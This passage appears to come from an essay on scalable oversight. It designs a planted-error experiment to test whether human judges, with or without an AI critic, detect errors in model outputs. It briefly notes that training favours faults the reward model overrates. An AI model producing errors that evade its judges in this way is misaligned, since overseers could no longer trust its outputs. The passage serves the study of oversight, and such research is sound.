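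A direct test would plant errors in outputs that experts have verified, then measure the share that judges find, by severity and difficulty. Severity would be the harm the error would cause someone who relied on the output. Difficulty could be the time experts need to find the error without help. Some outputs would contain no errors, so judges couldn't succeed by objecting to everything. The experimenter would randomly assign judges to work alone or with an AI critic, and both groups would have the same time limit.

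*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of medical AI, offers a practical way to grade severity. Three annotators rate each error's harm and the researchers use the middle rating, but a senior physician reviews the case if the ratings differ widely. The study never counts "cannot determine" as safe. A planted-error test needs the same rule, since a judge who can't tell whether an output is dangerous hasn't found the error.

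Judges should also compare each faulty output with its correct version, because they may notice an error and still prefer the faulty output. With 250 independent judgments for each combination of severity and difficulty, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a 10 percent detection rate from a 30 percent rate.

Planted errors may be easier to find than those a trained model makes, because training favors faults that the reward model scores too highly. The experimenter should therefore also include real errors from the latest model, confirmed by a program or by experts with no time limit, and repeat the test after each round of training. If training removes the easy errors in the example above, the same judges will find only about 5 percent of the rest.
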